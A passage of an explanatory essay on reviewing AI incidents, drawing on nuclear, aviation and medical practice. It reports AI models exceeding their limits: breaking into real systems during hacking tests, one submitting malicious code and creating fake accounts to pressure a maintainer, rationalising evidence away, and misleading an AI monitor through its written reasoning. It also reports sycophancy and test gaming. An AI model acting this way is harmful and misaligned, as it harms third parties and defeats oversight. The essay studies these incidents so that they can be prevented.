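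4. Extend the line to rarer prompts. It might run from the worst prompt in 1,000 to the worst in 100,000.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of this kind, the forecasts were too low about a third of the time. That margin is wide, but a forecast within it may still be enough to distinguish a failure that a developer should expect every week from one it may never see.

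The researchers never checked a forecast for a deployment more than a thousand times larger than the test, and they assumed that users would send the same kinds of prompts as the testers. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, showed that the forecast comes out too low if real use includes a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks, because it is based only on the other kinds. On real user prompts marked as toxic, it underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models they tried. In one example, chosen because the error was large, the forecast was too low by a factor of about sixty, although the larger set had only about eight times as many prompts as the test. They propose training models so that their worst failures are easier to predict. This worked well in two simple test settings, but developers would have to retrain a model to measure it.

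Other follow-ups from 2026 reduce the number of samples needed to measure rare failures. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, and then correct for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times more likely than the original to write a particular answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a case. The method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing, but it requires access to the model's weights, which a developer has and most outside researchers don't.

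Another approach breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one prompt in ten reaches a first level of severity, one in ten of those reaches a second, and so on, six levels are enough to measure a one-in-a-million event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses this method for probabilities as low as one in a billion. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used it to measure how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers, without access to the models' internals. But the prompts came from a mathematical procedure, and the researchers warn against treating their results as rates in real use.

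These methods help most once a developer knows roughly which prompts to worry about, because they can't identify a kind of prompt that nobody thought to include. An incident report sometimes reveals one, which is a good reason to take a single strange report seriously even when the forecasts look fine.

### Rating severity

Severity is harder to measure than frequency, partly because experts disagree about it. The AI Incident Tracker, a project at MIT, uses language models to classify cases from the AI Incident Database. For the *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read reports of ten incidents. For each incident, they rated the severity of ten types of harm and classified the cause, the kind of risk and the risk level under the EU AI Act. They then discussed their differences and agreed on a single set of answers, which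 the team compared with the ratings of eight models.

Before that discussion, the two reviewers' agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several models agreed with the final severity answers at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. The models did much worse on the EU risk levels, where four of the eight scored below chance. After the team clarified its instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human benchmark on every classification.

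That result is weaker than it sounds, partly because the team refined the instructions on the same ten incidents it used for the final test. The comparison also probably favoured the models, because the reviewers had to match each other's first impressions, while the models had to match an answer from which discussion had removed some individual quirks. The benchmark for severity was also low. Models seem good enough to do a first sort of thousands of reports, but one severity score, from a model or a person, is weak grounds for closing a worrying case.

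Rating a failure by the harm it actually caused also gives every near miss a score close to zero. The nuclear industry has a way to avoid this problem.

### How nuclear regulators score a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) runs the Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which scores events at nuclear plants by how likely they were to damage the reactor core. An expert group recommended the programme in 1978, and the NRC set it up in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island showed why it was needed. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) explains that the main aim was to assess the risk from all American plants together, not from each one separately.

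For a sudden event, such as a plant losing its outside power supply, analysts calculate the probability that the event would lead to core damage. If only two independent safeguards remained, one that fails once in 100 times and one that fails once in 1,000, that probability would be one in 100,000. For a faulty part, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage over the whole time it lasted.

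An event generally counts as a precursor if it scores at least one in a million, though the threshold is higher for some sudden events. An event that scores at least one in a thousand is a "significant" precursor, and the NRC aims to have none in any year. In 2002 it identified one that involved several simultaneous defects at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio.

*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes how the staff screened out 141 of the 165 event reports they received from plants in 2024 and analysed the other 24. They found nine precursors among the 24 and a tenth through an inspection.

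The scores don't always match how alarming an event looks. At the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee, an operator closed the wrong valve and disabled half of a cooling system while the other half was out for maintenance. The operator reopened the valve four minutes later, and the NRC judged the risk very low. At Catawba in South Carolina, a controller failed on a ventilation fan in the room that houses an emergency generator. That fault counted as a precursor, with an exposure time of 274 days.

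AI developers can't do the same calculation yet. The NRC has detailed models of each plant and decades of data on how often pumps and generators fail, and it uses the precursor programme partly to check those models against experience. Nobody has comparable figures for the safeguards around an AI agent, so a score of "one in 40,000" would mostly be invented.

But reviewers can still ask which safeguards were left and how far anyone should have relied on them. When Anthropic's model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, the website's spam filter kept the tip from reaching an investigator. Without the filter, the next safeguard would have been a detective's scepticism. The case caused almost no harm, but it looks much more serious when judged by what was left to prevent harm.

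### Heinrich's triangle

A much older approach counts near misses instead of scoring failures. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed that out of every 330 workplace accidents of the same kind, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers drew this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many concluded that the ratio was roughly fixed and that a company could prevent deaths by reducing minor accidents of any sort.

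Triage would be easy if AI systems produced about one disaster for every 300 harmless failures. A developer could then count harmless sandbox escapes and divide by 300 to estimate how many disasters to expect.

The safety engineer Fred Manuele, one of the most persistent critics, pointed out that Heinrich's original records have not survived, so nobody can check the ratio, and that later editions of the book described the 330 accidents differently. The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, which killed 15 people, became the standard counterexample. An independent panel found that BP had treated its low rate of personal injuries as a sign that the refinery was under control. But that rate mostly reflected accidents such as slips and falls, which have little to do with the risk of an explosion.

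However, a 2018 study of more than 25,000 American mining establishments by Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore found that those with more of the less serious incidents were also more likely to have a death. This supports a connection between small accidents and large ones, though not a fixed ratio.

The nuclear figures show why relying on counts can mislead. Hunter reports 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, two of which account for about 65% of the total risk. Preventing half of the other 72 would have removed less than a fifth of the risk.

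Near misses are most informative about accidents that share their causes. In 1974, a United crew nearly hit the ground after misunderstanding a clearance. Six weeks later, a TWA crew misunderstood the same clearance and crashed, killing everyone on board. Hundreds of reports about unrelated mistakes would have been less useful for preventing that crash than the one about the United flight. Counts of near misses also depend on how often people report them. If a developer persuades its staff to report twice as many, its ratio of near misses to accidents doubles even though the danger stays the same.

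### Choosing what to review in full

A developer with 30,000 episodes could start by grouping those that seem to share a cause, since one review may cover hundreds of them. Suppose that left 10,000 separate cases. If the developer then screened out about 85% of them, the same share of reports that the NRC screened out in 2024, it would still have 1,500 to review, so it would also need to prioritize them.

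Multiplying frequency by severity works badly when both numbers are guesses. It seems safer to look at severity first. A single episode deserves a full review if it caused serious harm, or if little besides luck prevented such harm. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called the break-in at Hugging Face the most severe incident the company has seen, according to Mills. Hundreds of agents had coordinated the attack through a message board. Some at OpenAI consider it a one-off, but even if they are right, the incident was severe enough to justify an investigation.

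Frequency is a better guide for milder failures. At a billion conversations a day, GPT-5.4's rate of calculator hacking would mean about 350,000 cases. Each case misleads someone slightly, and together they are well worth fixing, but engineers may be able to do that without a formal inquiry. A mild failure should get higher priority if its rate is rising, or if the same behaviour could do much more damage in a system with wider permissions.

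Severity ratings are so unreliable that some serious cases will be rejected. To reduce this risk, reviewers can keep the higher rating when two raters disagree, until someone looks at the case more closely. They can also reread a random sample of the rejected cases and apply the rule of three again. If they reread 300 and find none that deserved a full review, they can be fairly confident that no more than 1% of all the rejected cases did, though that could still be 85 cases out of 8,500.

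## Finding out why it happened

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. A faulty set-up had connected the tests to the internet, and the models seemed to have mistaken real companies for part of the exercise. Anthropic revised this explanation in September, after a longer investigation found that the models had explained away strong evidence that they were on the real internet. Its first explanation had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

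The explanation matters because it determines the remedy. If the connection was the only problem, fixing it would be enough. But if the models also tend to dismiss signs that they are doing harm, they could still cause damage elsewhere, through a connection that is supposed to be there.

### Keeping the evidence

Reviewers depend on records that people must keep before they know there will be an incident. *Quality review of an adverse incident reporting system and root cause analysis* (Khorsandi, Skouras and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 81 incidents that surgical staff at a hospital in Dundee had reported as serious. Vital information was missing from 31 of the reports. When the researchers interviewed staff between two months and five years after the events, 43% of those who had reported or analysed an incident couldn't recall the full details or didn't remember it at all.

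With an AI agent, logs can do much of the work of memory. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that developers keep:

- everything that went into and came out of the model, including the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's prompts, any web pages the model read, its written reasoning and its actions
- the exact version and settings of the model and the software around it, with a log of what changed between versions
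- for each tool, what it allowed the agent to do, how the agent got access, any errors, and the state of the tool before and after (such as the contents of a shopping basket)

A model's logs won't show that a manager overruled an engineer. Sidhu and colleagues add organisational records, such as those showing who approved a change, which safeguards were supposed to be in place and whom staff should have alerted.

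The same logs may contain users' medical questions, passwords and business secrets, which are good reasons to delete them. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved business customers had agreements under which Anthropic or OpenAI stored nothing. Anthropic took about nine or ten weeks to notice that its model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip. If a customer's agent had sent the tip and Anthropic had deleted the log after 30 days, investigators might have had no record to examine.

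Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping full logs for a default period, and for longer if an investigation begins or the agent handles financial or other sensitive tasks. The incident report would contain a redacted version of the logs, and investigators could ask for the rest. Replacing names with codes doesn't fully protect privacy. Sidhu and colleagues point out that attackers can sometimes still work out who the people are.

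### Four explanations of one small failure

Suppose a clinic uses an AI agent to manage its calendar. On Friday the receptionist asks it to delete the "test bookings", meaning a dozen dummy entries left over from when the software supplier set up the system. The agent deletes those along with 40 patients' blood test appointments, and replies that the test bookings are gone. On Monday patients arrive for appointments that no longer exist. One of them, who takes a blood thinner and needs regular tests, goes home without one.

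The agent used to ask for confirmation before every change, but the practice manager switched this off in March. The clinic backs up its calendar every Sunday, and the latest backup has overwritten the copy that still contained the appointments.

The simplest method is the five whys, which Toyota made famous. Reviewers ask why the failure happened, then why that happened, and so on:

1. Why did the patients have no appointments? The agent had deleted them.
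2. Why could it delete 40 appointments without anyone noticing? It didn't have to ask first.
3. Why not? The manager had switched off confirmations.
4. Why? The agent asked for confirmation about 80 times a day, and staff were clicking "yes" without reading.
5. Why so often? The supplier had set it to ask about every change, however small.

This takes ten minutes and traces "the AI made a mistake" to a setting that someone can change. But another team might have asked why the agent chose those bookings. They would have found that "test" had two meanings in this calendar, and that the supplier had tried the agent only at dental practices, which don't usually take blood. Both chains of causes are correct, but neither leads to the overwritten backup.

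Khorsandi and colleagues call "root cause" a misnomer for this reason. In the clinic, either a sensible confirmation step or clearer labels might have been enough. When an incident form has room for only one cause, people will argue about which one to write down.

A fault tree makes room for several. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. They put the failure at the top and worked down through the conditions that could produce it, marking whether all of them were necessary or any one was enough. The clinic's patients lose their appointments only if all three of these things happen:

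- The agent selects the wrong bookings, because the request is unclear, an entry has the wrong label or the agent misreads it. Any one of these is enough.
- Nobody stops the deletion.
- Nobody can restore the bookings in time.

If reviewers know how often each part fails, they can calculate how likely the whole failure is. Say the agent selects the wrong bookings in one in 200 bulk deletions, staff miss one in ten of these mistakes when the agent asks them to confirm, and the backup is useless half the time. The probability of losing appointments is then 1/200 × 1/10 × 1/2, or one in 4,000. Without confirmations it rises to one in 400, so the manager's decision seems to have made the loss ten times as likely.

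However, the result depends on the tree being accurate. Staff had been clicking "yes" without reading, so they might have missed nearly every mistake even before March. If so, switching off confirmations changed very little. The calculation also assumes that the parts fail independently, and it leaves out any branch that nobody thought to draw. Sidhu and colleagues mention work by Simon Mylius that uses language models to suggest possible causes from incident reports. This could help reviewers find missing branches, as long as they treat the suggestions as guesses to check.

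James Reason, the psychologist who proposed asking whether a colleague would have made the same mistake, compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are mistakes made on the day, like the receptionist's wording. Others may have been there for months, like the weekly backup. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann turned this picture into the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which aviation investigators use to code accidents at four levels:

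| Level | In the clinic |
|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | The receptionist makes an ambiguous request, and the agent deletes real appointments |
| Preconditions | "Test" has two meanings, and staff are used to dismissing 80 confirmations a day |
| Unsafe supervision | The manager switches off confirmations and puts nothing in their place |
| Organisational influences | The clinic lets one person change safety settings alone |

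Standard codes let investigators compare hundreds of accidents and find recurring causes, such as poor supervision. But the scheme was made for people, so a coder has to decide whether an AI agent counts as a crew member or equipment. The Swiss cheese model can also make accidents look like bad luck when the failures share a cause. If the clinic had switched off confirmations and cut back on backups in the same drive to save money, that drive would explain why both safeguards were weak at once.

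Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a different approach called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). She treats an accident as a loss of control, which can happen even when every part works as designed. Reviewers draw a diagram of who controls what. The supplier chooses the agent's default settings, the manager sets its permissions, the receptionist gives it instructions, and the agent changes the calendar. At each point, they ask which limit should have applied, what information the person or system had, and what feedback they received.

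The receptionist was thinking of a dozen dummy entries, and the agent's reply contained no number. If the agent had said it deleted 52 bookings, the receptionist would probably have noticed on Friday, while the backup was still good. The other methods could easily miss this because nothing had broken and the agent had replied exactly as the supplier designed it to. The supplier never heard that customers were switching off confirmations.

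STAMP takes much longer than the five whys, requires cooperation from people outside the clinic, and produces a long list of weaknesses without showing which matters most. For a failure this small, the five whys plus a question about feedback are probably enough. A serious incident justifies the longer analysis, and a fault tree is worth adding when somebody has real failure rates.

### Adapting the methods to AI

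Ezell and colleagues wanted a framework that would treat an AI agent as neither a pilot nor a pump. They sort the causes of an incident into three groups:

- System factors are the same wherever people use the agent. They include its training data, its training methods, the system prompt, and the scaffolding (the software that connects the model to its tools).
- Contextual factors belong to the particular situation, such as an unclear task, a tool with too many permissions or a misleading web page.
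- Cognitive errors are mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. The researchers use these words to classify behaviour, without assuming that the agent thinks like a person.

In the clinic case, the supplier's narrow testing points to a system factor, while the ambiguous request and the permission to delete in bulk are contextual factors. The cognitive error was in understanding, because the agent read the entries correctly but misjudged which ones the receptionist meant.

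Investigators need particular records for each group. In 2025, security researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, disclose private information. Ezell and colleagues couldn't tell from the public notices whether Copilot had mistaken the email's hidden instructions for its user's, or had recognized the difference and followed them anyway. The two errors might need different fixes, and only Microsoft had the logs that could help show which one had occurred.

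One weakness is that none of the three groups is specifically for management decisions, whereas HFACS has a level for them. A reviewer using the newer framework could describe the clinic's agent in detail and still leave out the manager.

*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) adapts the hospital morbidity and mortality conference to mistakes involving clinical AI. Surgeons have long used these conferences to review cases that went badly and learn from them without assigning blame. In the new format, the clinician who noticed the problem records what the AI received, what it produced, what a safe answer would have been and what staff did next. Investigators add the model version and logs if they can get them. If the logs are missing, they continue the review and record the absence as a problem to fix.

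Reviewers then classify the case in four steps: the trigger that exposed the weakness, the mechanism that produced the risk, the effect on care and the corrective action. Mui and colleagues tried this on five illustrative cases:

| Case | What the AI failed to take into account | One proposed safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Refill of methotrexate, with a pill bottle that said "daily" | The dose may be weekly, and taking it daily can be dangerous | Automatic check of how often the patient takes it |
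| Antibiotic for an older patient on warfarin, a blood thinner | This antibiotic strengthens warfarin and can cause bleeding | Automatic interaction check |
| Antibiotic for a child's ear infection | The dose depends on the child's weight | Compulsory calculation by weight |
| Oestrogen contraceptive after an earlier blood clot | Oestrogen raises the risk of another clot | Review of clot history before a refill |
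| Surgery on a patient taking long-term steroids | The body may not make enough of its own steroid hormones under stress | Screening for steroid use before surgery |

Two clinicians classified the cases separately and agreed on all 20. Their agreement is weak evidence because the cases were clear-cut examples and the raters' initials match those of two of the paper's authors.

The "mechanism" step also tends to restate the mistake. Calling the warfarin case a failure to recognise a drug interaction doesn't explain why the AI failed to recognise it. Warfarin may have been missing from the information the AI received, or it may have been included but had no effect on the output. A hospital that buys its AI from a vendor may never find out which, but an automatic interaction check would help in either case, provided the check has access to the patient's full list of drugs.

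### Hindsight bias

Whatever method reviewers use, they already know the outcome. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and to judge how likely various outcomes had been. Readers who weren't told the result gave a British victory an average probability of about 34%, compared with about 57% among those told that the British had won. Readers told that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome a higher probability instead. In another experiment, Fischhoff asked people who knew the result to answer as if they didn't, and they still gave inflated probabilities.

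A reviewer who knows about the blood tests will think the instruction "delete the test bookings" was obviously risky. But the receptionist may have given dozens of equally vague instructions, all of which worked.

Telling reviewers to be careful isn't enough. They can use records made at the time to reconstruct what each person knew at each moment, ask colleagues who haven't heard the outcome to judge the same decision, and check how often the supposed warning sign appeared when nothing went wrong.

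American investigators faced this problem after geese disabled both engines of a US Airways jet leaving New York in January 2009 and the captain landed on the Hudson River. In simulators, some pilots who turned back immediately reached a runway, but they knew what was coming. When the investigators added 35 seconds for a crew to understand the situation and decide what to do, the simulated aircraft crashed before reaching the airport.

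### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's review of a sycophantic update to GPT-4o is a good test of whether reviewers can fairly identify a missed warning. The company released the update on 25 April 2025, when GPT-4o was the main model in ChatGPT. The new version praised poor ideas, validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later and published a longer review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

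The update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also had evidence that memory of earlier conversations could make the sycophancy worse. According to the company's account, quoted by Ezell and colleagues, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have caused the problem. Reviewers who insisted on a single root cause would have had to choose one of these changes.

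The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in A/B tests, in which a small share of users received the new version and seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update despite their concerns, a decision it later called wrong.

The testers were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, so OpenAI did not necessarily ignore a clear warning. The review also doesn't include how often testers had made similar remarks about updates that turned out fine. If they made them about every second release, the remarks were a much weaker warning than they now seem.

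It is fairer to criticize OpenAI for lacking a suitable test, because that criticism doesn't depend on knowing the outcome. OpenAI already had guidelines against sycophancy in its models, and staff had discussed the risk for some time, yet no evaluation in the launch process measured it. The A/B tests couldn't fill the gap because they measured whether users liked the answers, which was also roughly what the thumbs-up ratings had trained the model to achieve. In Reason's terms, two safeguards shared a weakness. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process.

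### Running the incident again

Investigators can replay an incident by having the same model continue from any chosen moment in the record. This comes closer to recreating the incident than a flight simulator does, because a simulator can reproduce the aircraft but not the same pilot with the same memories.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used replays to investigate an incident of its own. UK AISI's *Incident Report* reports that the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026, during a test of the models' hacking abilities. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and disabled some safety filters. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of its 43 runs, affecting real people and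 organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and the institute knows of no real-world harm.

During the run, the model had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas". In August the institute was still uncertain how far the model had recognised them as real people, according to the technical paper that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. If the model had attacked because it thought the maintainer was fictional, then telling it otherwise should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this in October:

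1. On long tasks, a model regularly summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. The researchers produced a summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code.
2. They added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and that the model was on the real internet.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access invented the responses from websites and other tools, so nobody was at risk.
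4. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack was within the scope of the test and whether it would harm anyone.

The added information changed the model's answers but not its behaviour. With about four additions, it said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. The rate fell only when the researchers added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, after which it attacked in three runs out of 25.

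So a mistaken belief about the maintainer can't be the whole explanation. The model's reasoning also suggests this. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file. The researchers identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Honest confusion would probably have produced some mistakes that supported the opposite conclusion.

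Five of the six other models in the comparison also attacked in situations where, if asked, they said the attack would harm real people. This result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap between answers and actions only in Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. The sixth model, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack, but this may be partly because it more often reasoned that someone might be testing its alignment. The researchers left an eighth model, GPT-6 Astra, out of these results because it recognised the simulation too often.

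That is the main weakness of replays. The maintainer in the replay was simulated, so a model that suspected this was right. Järviniemi and colleagues argue that evaluators should still treat the behaviour as important evidence, since the July incident happened on the real internet and some models have described real deployments as simulations. Another limitation is that the replay began when the model was about to act on its plan. The model might have responded differently if it had been given the same facts at the start.

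### Separating the misconfiguration from the conduct

The institute had connected its models to the internet on purpose, whereas the connection in Anthropic's four incidents was accidental. All four happened in tests built by the same outside company. The model was told in each prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated, so the open connection was a root cause of all of them.

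It doesn't explain what the models did once they were connected. Anthropic investigated this for three of the incidents by replaying them with different evidence or instructions:

| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was real | It acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but acted against it just as often |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was on the public internet | It abandoned its original route every time, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing |
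| Claude Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was real | It engaged with the company's system in 67% of runs, compared with 69% before |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |
| Internal research model | Permission to give up if the test had broken down | It gave up every time, when replayed from the point where it lost its target |

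The same open connection led to different kinds of misconduct. Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company, but assumed it had permission because the company's name nearly matched the fictional target's. Clear limits on its authority would probably have stopped it. Mythos 5 dismissed evidence that it was on the real internet, and hints did not change its behaviour. Anthropic calls the first problem recklessness and the second biased reasoning, and considers the Mythos 5 case the most worrying.

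Reminders also wore off quickly. When the researchers told Mythos 5 to touch only the systems named in its task, it stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent actions made it more likely to keep going.

The set-up was more to blame in the fourth incident. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the test, but the command failed because of another misconfiguration. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, and in the meantime it broke into someone else's machine. Anthropic hasn't replayed this case, but the internal research model gave up readily when it had permission, so a working exit might well have prevented the break-in.

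Anthropic then tried to trace the biased reasoning back to training and found no definitive cause. It saw mild forms in about 2% to 3% of Mythos 5's training episodes, such as arguing that a shortcut was technically within the rules. The rate didn't rise as training went on, which suggests that training wasn't directly rewarding the habit. Newer models showed less of it, and adding more alignment training reduced it further. Anthropic also found a gap in its own process, because before these incidents it had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

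A developer investigating its own product has a stake in the outcome. Blaming a partner's misconfiguration would have been more convenient than blaming the model, so the September revision counts in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic has also given METR, an independent evaluator, access to transcripts and staff for an investigation that will initially last eight weeks.

### A model's account of its own reasons

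Asking the model why it did something is much quicker than replaying the incident a hundred times, but the answer depends heavily on how the question is asked. In 75% of replays, Opus 4.7 answered that it had authority to enter the company's system. When the researchers asked who had granted that authority and whether it covered a real company, the model answered every time that it had none. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read.

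A model's written reasoning has similar problems, even when it isn't answering a question. During the incident, Mythos 5 identified only about 1% of what it encountered as signs of the real internet. When the researchers showed fresh copies of the model the same material one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. Ezell and colleagues warn that a model's stated reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its actions. They also cite a 2025 experiment in which penalising a model for thinking about cheating taught it to hide those thoughts, so training against bad reasoning can destroy this evidence.

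Misleading reasoning can also cause monitors to miss misconduct. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself an AI model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. When the researchers hid the reasoning and showed the monitor only what had happened, it flagged about half of the actions.

The model's account still has some value. Accident investigators interview people even though people also misremember and rationalise their decisions, and then check what they hear against the flight recorder. Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its replays, because researchers have more experience interpreting reasoning and answers, and because small choices in the set-up can affect a replay. Comparing two versions of a replay is more reliable than relying on the percentage from either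 one, since a flaw in the set-up will often affect both.

The case of the internal research model shows why both kinds of evidence are useful. Near the end of its run, the model recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs, and it never did so when the real name was replaced with a fictitious one. Recognising the company made a difference, but the model usually carried on anyway. Someone who had read only the transcript would probably conclude that the model stops when it realises its target is real.

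## What broad restrictions prevent and what they cost

Finding the cause of a rare failure can take months, and a developer may restrict the system for all users in the meantime. The harm this does is hard to see, because people don't file incident reports when a restriction keeps them from getting an answer. Medicine has much more experience with such measures than AI does, and doctors still disagree about one from 2004.

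### The boxed warning on antidepressants

In October 2004 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordered its most prominent kind of warning, printed in a black box on the label, for every antidepressant. The warning was that the drugs can increase suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents, and the FDA extended it to young adults in 2007. It covers all antidepressants and all young patients. Doctors may still prescribe the drugs, so the warning isn't formally a restriction, but its critics argue that many doctors responded by not prescribing them.

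There is good evidence that antidepressants increase the risk of suicidal thoughts or behaviour in young people. The FDA pooled 24 short trials of nine antidepressants, with 4,587 young participants. Psychiatric Times' *Reexamining the Link Between Antidepressants and Suicidality in Children and Adolescents* reports that about 4% of those who took a drug showed suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those on a placebo. None of the participants died by suicide. The FDA considered the differences between individual drugs too weak to exempt any of them.

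Adults under 25 faced a similar risk. An analysis of 372 trials with about 99,000 adults found that the odds of attempting suicide among those under 25 were 2.3 times as high on antidepressants as on a placebo. *In Defense of the Boxed Warning* (Stone, Mosholder and Hammad, 2026) reports that the effect was neutral between ages 25 and 64 and protective from 65. The absolute risk was small. FDA reviewers found about five extra cases of suicidal thoughts or behaviour per thousand people aged 18 to 24, according to Scientific American's *Risks and Benefits Collide in Expanded Suicide Warning for Antidepressants*.

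These trials randomly assigned patients to the drug or a placebo, so the drug is the most likely explanation for the difference. But *Duty to Warn* (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020) points out that most trials excluded actively suicidal patients and gave the others regular clinical attention. The trials therefore can't show whether antidepressants cause or prevent deaths in ordinary practice.

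The FDA wanted doctors to watch young patients more closely because a patient who gets worse soon after starting an antidepressant may be having a side effect. A doctor who mistakes this for ordinary depression might raise the dose.

### Did the warning cost lives?

In *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings*, Soumerai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) identified 34 studies of outcomes after the warnings and relied on the 11 with the strongest designs. Only one of the 11 measured whether doctors monitored patients more closely, and it found no evidence that they did. Several found that young people received less care. The Hospitalist reported declines of 20% to 40% in visits about depression and 20% to 50% in antidepressant use. Suicides then rose, as did drug poisonings, which some researchers use as a proxy for suicide attempts.

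In 2014, Christine Lu and colleagues reported the rise in poisonings, using the records of more than seven million people. According to NEJM Journal Watch's summary, antidepressant use fell by 31% among adolescents and 24% among young adults, while poisonings rose by 22% and 34% respectively. That was about 77 extra poisonings among 2.5 million young people. The number of suicides did not change.

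A later study did link the warning to deaths. In *Increases in Suicide Deaths Among Adolescents and Young Adults*, Lu, Penfold and colleagues (2020) noted that youth suicide had been falling between 1990 and 2002. They compared later suicides with a projection of that trend and estimated that there may have been 5,958 excess suicides by 2010. The estimate depends on the assumption that the decline would have continued.

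Khan and colleagues cite the same number of deaths in a 2026 article for the Cato Institute, where they ask the FDA to remove the boxed warning. They blame fear of lawsuits. A doctor who prescribes the drug and then loses a patient has to explain why the warning didn't apply, while one who doesn't prescribe it can cite the warning in defence.

Stone and colleagues dispute almost every step of this argument. Between 2004 and 2007, while prescribing to young people fell by a fifth, the suicide rate fell by 46% among girls aged 10 to 14 and by 30% among girls aged 15 to 19. These figures exaggerate the decline because girls' suicide rates were unusually high in 2004. Measured from 2003, the declines were only about 5% and 8%. Still, if lost prescriptions were causing thousands of deaths, the rates should have risen in those years instead of falling.

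Prescribing had returned to its old level by about 2011 and kept growing, but the steep rise in suicide among girls began only in 2013 or 2014. Stone and colleagues also doubt that the warning explains the whole fall in prescribing, which affected every age group up to 54. Several big brands were losing patent protection at the time, and manufacturers cut promotional spending by about 35% between 2004 and 2006.

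Spielmans and colleagues also question the poisoning figures. They cite critics who found that the measure detects only 40% of suicide attempts and that about a third of the poisonings it counts were not attempts. They add that antidepressant use in the 2014 study changed by less than one percentage point. Such a small change makes a large effect on the whole population harder to believe, though it is consistent with the 31% figure because few adolescents took the drugs to begin with.

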